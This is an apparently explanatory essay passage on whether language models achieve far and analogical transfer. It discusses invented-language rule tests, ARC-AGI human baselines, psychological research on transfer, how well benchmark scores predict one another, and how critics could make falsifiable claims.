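The proverbs and physical laws in these tests are familiar even when the stories and grids are new. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further from the training data by inventing language rules that conflict with ordinary usage. They wanted to test a strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model writes.

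They tested three families of rules. They described each rule in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran every model 50 times per rule. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B (with and without written reasoning), OLMo 2 and a version of Llama 3 not trained to follow instructions.

The first family used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the model wrote a story without seeing a list of the pairs. In another, the prompt included the list, but the model had to write in ordinary English. In the third, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language. The table shows the share of letter pairs in a typical story that came from the list.

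| | Ordinary story | List shown, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

(For all models except Llama, the researchers first removed text that was not part of the story.)

The last two columns are far apart for the first three models, which evidently responded to the prompt's instructions for using the symbols. If these models had merely repeated unusual symbols from the prompt, the two columns would be similar. For Llama, the difference was not statistically significant.

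In the second family, models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in -qw next to each ordinary verb. When a second version of the prompt stressed that the added verb should be unrelated to the ordinary one, every model chose verbs with less similar meanings. This goes against the strong tendency of neighbouring English words to belong to the same topic.

The third family comes closest to analogical transfer, because the model had to translate between two invented languages while preserving relations such as tense and kinship. One of the rules swapped the tense endings:

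| Tense | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copied -qw into its translation would change the past tense to the future tense. The task had about 15 such requirements. A harder version had about 17, and its answers used numbers and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt.

On the first task, all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. Random strings are easy to beat here, since the prompt and answer share characters and copying some of them would help. On the harder task, which removes that advantage, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, ahead of Qwen3 without reasoning. The two versions of Qwen3 are the same model, so most of the improvement came from written reasoning,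 which had also helped GPT-4 with shuffled alphabets.

### How much do the invented languages prove?

Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly. A model that only continued familiar sequences of characters would be extremely unlikely to do this by chance, so even a few exact matches count heavily against the strong parrot view. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They also accept that everything the models did could be called pattern matching if a pattern can be abstract enough, and their evidence concerns how abstract the patterns are.

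The rules were probably new to the models. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. This evidence is strongest for OLMo, because one of the collections was its own training data. OLMo followed the story and verb rules but showed no clear success on the hardest translation. The search is weaker evidence for GPT-4o and Qwen3, whose training data are private.

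The prompt states every rule, so the study does not show that models can find a relation and apply it in a new domain. A solver can follow the table of tense endings without noticing any resemblance between the two languages. In the terms used for human analogies, the experiment tests the last step, inference, after the researchers have done the retrieval and most of the mapping. Its results are compatible with ARCANA's low scores, because a model may apply a strange rule correctly when the prompt states it, yet fail to work out a rule about melting ice from three examples.

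### Three designs side by side

| | ARCANA | Proverb stories | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models tested | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B |
| Where the source comes from | The solver's general knowledge | The prompt | No separate source; the prompt states the rules |
| Who finds the relation | The solver | The solver | The researchers |
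| What is unfamiliar | The link between a real event and a grid | The particular stories, if the model has not seen the dataset | The symbols and how they combine |

Only ARCANA requires the solver to find the source, and even there the retrieval is easy, because melting ice is common knowledge and half of the prompts told the model to look for something of the sort. None of the three designs tests whether a model spontaneously remembers one particular earlier case, as the students had to remember the story of the general. A tester could place a solved problem among many irrelevant documents, later pose a disguised version of it, and compare the model's success with and without a hint. Today's models may already know the converging-rays solution, so the tester could also pose the same problem to a model without the solved case to see whether the case was needed.

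The evidence also lags behind the models. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, found no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. The proverb stories and ARCANA have since filled part of that gap, but none of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of Gemini 4. Astra solves 95.8% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so it should find ARCANA's grids much easier than GPT-5.2 did. If it still failed the cat and tide puzzles while solving equally complex ones with no real-world source, that would be much better evidence of a specific weakness in far transfer than any score so far.

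## Is transfer a fair and useful standard?

Without a hint, most of Gick and Holyoak's students did not connect the fortress story with the tumour problem, although they had just memorised the story. A machine that fails a test of unprompted far transfer may therefore be doing no worse than most people. Some psychologists think people hardly transfer anything.

### Do people transfer what they learn?

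Douglas Detterman, the best-known sceptic, argued in the 1993 book *Transfer on Trial* that most studies fail to find transfer and that the others find it only by very generous criteria. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) quotes his account of the classic definition of transfer, "the degree to which a behavior will be repeated in a new situation". Detterman also advised teachers that "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (reprinted in Econlib, 2011).

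Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long dispute on comparisons between unlike cases. They describe nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for how far apart the two settings are. Applied to the fortress experiment without a hint, they look roughly like this:

| Dimension | What can differ | From fortress to tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A general principle |
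| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | Whether the solver must recall what to use | Must recall the story |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Warfare, then medicine |
| Physical context | The place | Little change |
| Temporal context | The time between the two | The same session |
| Functional context | The purpose | A memory test, then a problem |
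| Social context | Working alone or with others | Little change |
| Modality | Words, pictures or practical work | Words both times |

The standard example of far transfer is therefore far in subject matter but near in most other respects. When Catrambone and Holyoak lengthened the delay between the stories and the problem to a week, comparing two stories no longer helped students who had no hint. An ARC puzzle is near on almost every dimension, since the examples appear beside the test grid. Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single figure for far transfer would be misleading. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but nobody has tested many of the others. When Detterman calls transfer rare, he is averaging over all these conditions.

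Schwartz and colleagues object that the usual tests of transfer make people "look dumb" by giving them one attempt, with no feedback and nothing to consult. In an experiment by Kay Burgess, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were unworkable, so by the usual measure the college students' extra years of education had not transferred. Burgess then asked what they would like to know. The fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had caused the problem. Schwartz and colleagues count the college students' questions as evidence of transfer, because they show better preparation to learn. The experiment did not measure whether the college students would have learned faster. ARC-AGI-3 measures something like this speed of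 learning in machines, since the player can explore and is scored on how few actions it uses.

Detterman's argument limits how the standard can be used, because if most people don't recall the right story unprompted, a machine's failure to do so can't show that it lacks an ability people reliably have. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons in which the same people solved familiar and unfamiliar versions of a problem. The children solved letter-string problems as well in an invented alphabet as in the Latin one, while the models' scores fell by between 22 and 52 points.

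### Which people, and on which puzzles?

People do much better on short abstract puzzles than on stories they only partly remember. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people in two experiments a set of 75 puzzles called CogARC, chosen from ARC-AGI-1's public training set. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

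| | Supervised by video call | Online, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 220 |
| Recruited through | A university job board | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Average accuracy within three attempts | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| First-attempt success on the median puzzle | 69.4% | 73.9% |

Results varied widely around these averages. Online participants' scores ranged from 13.7% to 100%, and first-attempt success on individual puzzles ranged from 12.3% to 98.4%. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people gave the right grid on their first attempt, but more than 54 gave one of three common wrong grids. People, too, can settle on a rule the puzzle's author did not intend. With practice, participants became faster but slightly less accurate, which suggests that they weren't learning a trick for the format, although tiredness could have hidden some learning.

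All the participants were between 18 and 35, and about three in five of the online group had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also excluded 13 people who had solved ten puzzles or fewer. Scoring all 13 at zero would lower the online average only to about 76%, so who was recruited probably matters more. Patel raised this doubt in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, after Chollet said that average people had scored about 85% on ARC. Patel answered that Mechanical Turk workers are unlikely to be typical of humanity.

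The ARC Prize Foundation's statement that people can solve all of its later tasks describes what a panel can do, rather than what a typical person can do. A game could stay in ARC-AGI-3 if at least two out of ten people finished it, which would happen 85% of the time even if each person had only a 30% chance of finishing. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), people solve a randomly chosen ARC-AGI-2 puzzle 66% of the time, and OpenAI put the average tester at 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

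If a panel of people can solve a task, the task is possible and presented clearly enough. To show that people have an ability a model lacks, a tester needs to compare the model with ordinary people who have the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same view of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which is just below what a panel can achieve but far above what a typical person scores.

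The choice of task also favours people. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists abstraction from a few examples among the strengths of people, and scale and memorisation among those of machines. Transfer tests deliberately make scale and memorisation less useful. That is fair for testing whether a machine can manage without them, but a poor way to decide whether people or machines are more capable overall.

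### What if training covers nearly everything?

Patel also asked Chollet why a model should have to handle anything outside its training data if developers can put nearly everything in the training data. Detterman recommended a similar approach to teachers, advising them to teach each skill directly rather than hope for transfer.

Chollet replied that no amount of training can cover everything, because the possible tasks are infinite and the world changes every day. If the environment had been predictable enough, evolution could have encoded the right behaviour in our genes, as it has for many insects. A reader of the Econlib post raised a similar difficulty for Detterman, asking how a teacher, who can explain existing economic theory directly, could teach someone to imagine a new one.

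How much this matters depends on how often new situations come up. If a share *u* of what a system meets lies outside its training, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *u*) × accuracy on familiar cases + *u* × accuracy on new ones.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on familiar cases and 40% on new ones. If 1% of cases are new, its overall accuracy is 94.5%, and hardly anyone would notice the weakness. If 20% are new, its accuracy is 84%. Rare new cases matter more in long jobs. Even when only 1% of steps are new, a job with 100 independent steps has a 63% chance of including at least one. Developers can reduce the share of new cases by retraining, but it will rise again as the world changes.

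Relying on broad training instead of transfer means paying for retraining. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations of why models tend to improve at many things together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the improvements. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Broad training would succeed in either world, but in the contingent one every improvement would need its own data and computing. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models of 2024 and 2025, which were relatively good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

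Training on a broad range of tasks can also produce transfer instead of making it unnecessary. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that each correspond to a direction in space. The training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one central direction, so an angle of 180° would include every possible task. Networks trained with angles up to about 120° handled new tasks only from the training range, while those trained with wider angles also handled tasks outside it. At 120° the training range covered well over half of all directions, and every task had the same mathematical form, so the result is little evidence about transfer in a changing world. But it counts against Chollet's description of language models as a growing store of memorised programs, because varied training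 led the networks to a more general method.

The breadth objection succeeds for a fixed job. Chollet accepted in 2019 that skill at a task is the right measure when that task is the whole goal. A company that wants invoices sorted does not need to know how the system would handle an invented alphabet. The objection fails for work meant to produce something new, such as research, because the training data cannot contain the answers.

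### Do puzzle scores predict anything useful?

However, a model might be good at research and bad at puzzles. In July 2026 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in the mathematics of networks, but scored only 7.8% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Either the test was set up badly or a model can have one ability without the other.

OpenAI blamed the set-up, and changing two settings tripled the model's score on the public games. The company also cited other games the model had won, including a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Even with the better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average tester, so the set-up explains much of the contrast but probably not all of it. The comparison is also uneven, because the proof is a single impressive success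 while 7.8% is an average over many games. An average over a fixed list of open problems would be a fairer comparison. Within two months GPT-6 Astra had almost a full score, so the gap between the two abilities did not last long.

A large difference between two test scores doesn't show that the abilities they measure are unrelated, since one test may be harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, called broad knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal" because models scored over 90% on many parts of MMLU, a knowledge test, and under 20% on ARC-AGI-2. By late November, eleven entries in ARC Prize's results table had reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

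The same table shows how scores can differ while rankings agree. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Yet across the 19 entries with scores on both, the rank correlation is about 0.89, where 1 means the same order. Some of the differences may come from the harness.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In people, the equivalent factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores, and it predicts performance at work. The factor may be weakening as models specialise.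 Its share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but the second figure comes from only four models.

Evidence on abstract puzzles in particular is thinner. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between models' scores on a Raven-type test and their scores on ARC-AGI-2, but with only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Scores on the Raven-type test had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on eleven general benchmarks. Taken at face value, this means that abstract puzzles measure something that general benchmarks don't, but are a poor guide to performance on those benchmarks.

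High correlations have a weakness of their own, because newer models do better at nearly everything. What a buyer would want to know is whether a transfer score *t* helps to predict some useful ability *v* once the model's general score *g* is known. The partial correlation measures this:

*r*(*t*,*v*|*g*) = [*r*(*t*,*v*) − *r*(*t*,*g*) · *r*(*v*,*g*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*t*,*g*)²] · [1 − *r*(*v*,*g*)²]}.

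Suppose transfer and the useful ability correlate at 0.73. If each also correlates at 0.85 with the general score, their partial correlation controlling for that score is 0.03, and the transfer test adds almost nothing. If each correlates at 0.70 with the general score instead, the partial correlation is 0.47, and the test adds a good deal. Distinguishing these cases would take far more than six models.

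Two models can differ widely on one skill but barely at all on another that uses the same rule. In the PotARCin study by Beger and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more correct grids than Kimi K2.5 on the public puzzles, but the two were nearly level at writing the rule as a program (67% and 65%). Anyone choosing a model for a particular job should therefore test it on that job. A transfer test can help with the narrower question of whether the model's success on that job depends on features that may change.

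### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Critics of AI have a reputation for changing their standards. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever someone made a computer do something clever, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". He answers that the critics were often right, because in people, but not in machines, skill at a game like chess is a sign of a general ability to learn.

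A practical reason to replace a test is also that people design systems specifically to score well on it. The 2025 ARC contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues. Chollet noted in 2019 that the winning systems in such contests are often too specialised to use on real versions of the problem.

But replacing a benchmark with one that is harder for models makes low scores difficult to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced o3's record and the next benchmark together, and called the new one "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". If designers choose tasks because people can do them and models can't, the first scores are bound to be low, however capable the models are in general. Such scores show that a gap exists, but not that it is large or important. To estimate its size, designers would have to draw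 tasks from a range fixed in advance and keep the ones that models solve.

ARC Prize can fairly reply that it named each gap before models closed it. ARC-AGI-2 added rules that work in combination, and ARC-AGI-3 added exploring, finding a goal and planning. Setting a harder test also doesn't move the goalposts if the designers accept what the old one showed. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove general intelligence, and it has since acknowledged that Astra "clears this bar". Chollet changed his assessment after o3's result, crediting the model with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" in a statement that Willison reproduces.

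The explanations for failure are more open to the charge. In 2024 Chollet told Patel that a "critical mass of cases" in which models adapted to something truly new would persuade him, but he gave no number. He also said that a high ARC score would still reflect memorisation if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. That condition is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it when the training data are secret. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported that he again blamed the models' failures on their being "reliant on memorization and retrieval". Six months later Astra had almost a full score. No result could count against the theory if failures are always attributed to memorisation and successes to preparation.

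To avoid this, a critic should say in advance which result would prove them wrong, and fix the items, the harness and the passing mark before testing any model. With 200 matched pairs of familiar and new items, the standard error of a transfer gap is about three points, so a prediction that a model will lose at least ten points more than people could clearly fail. Other claims need different tests:

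| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A model solves familiar puzzles only because they are familiar | It loses no more accuracy than people do on matched new puzzles |
| Models need more experience than people to learn a new game | They need fewer actions than people on hidden games |
| Training cannot prepare a model for a changing world | A model that receives no further training does as well on kinds of task that appear later as on equally hard older ones |
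| Transfer tests reveal something useful that other benchmarks miss | They do not improve predictions of performance on new jobs once general scores are known |

Astra has already refuted the second claim for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The third would be easy to test, because the tester only has to keep an old model running and wait for the world to change.
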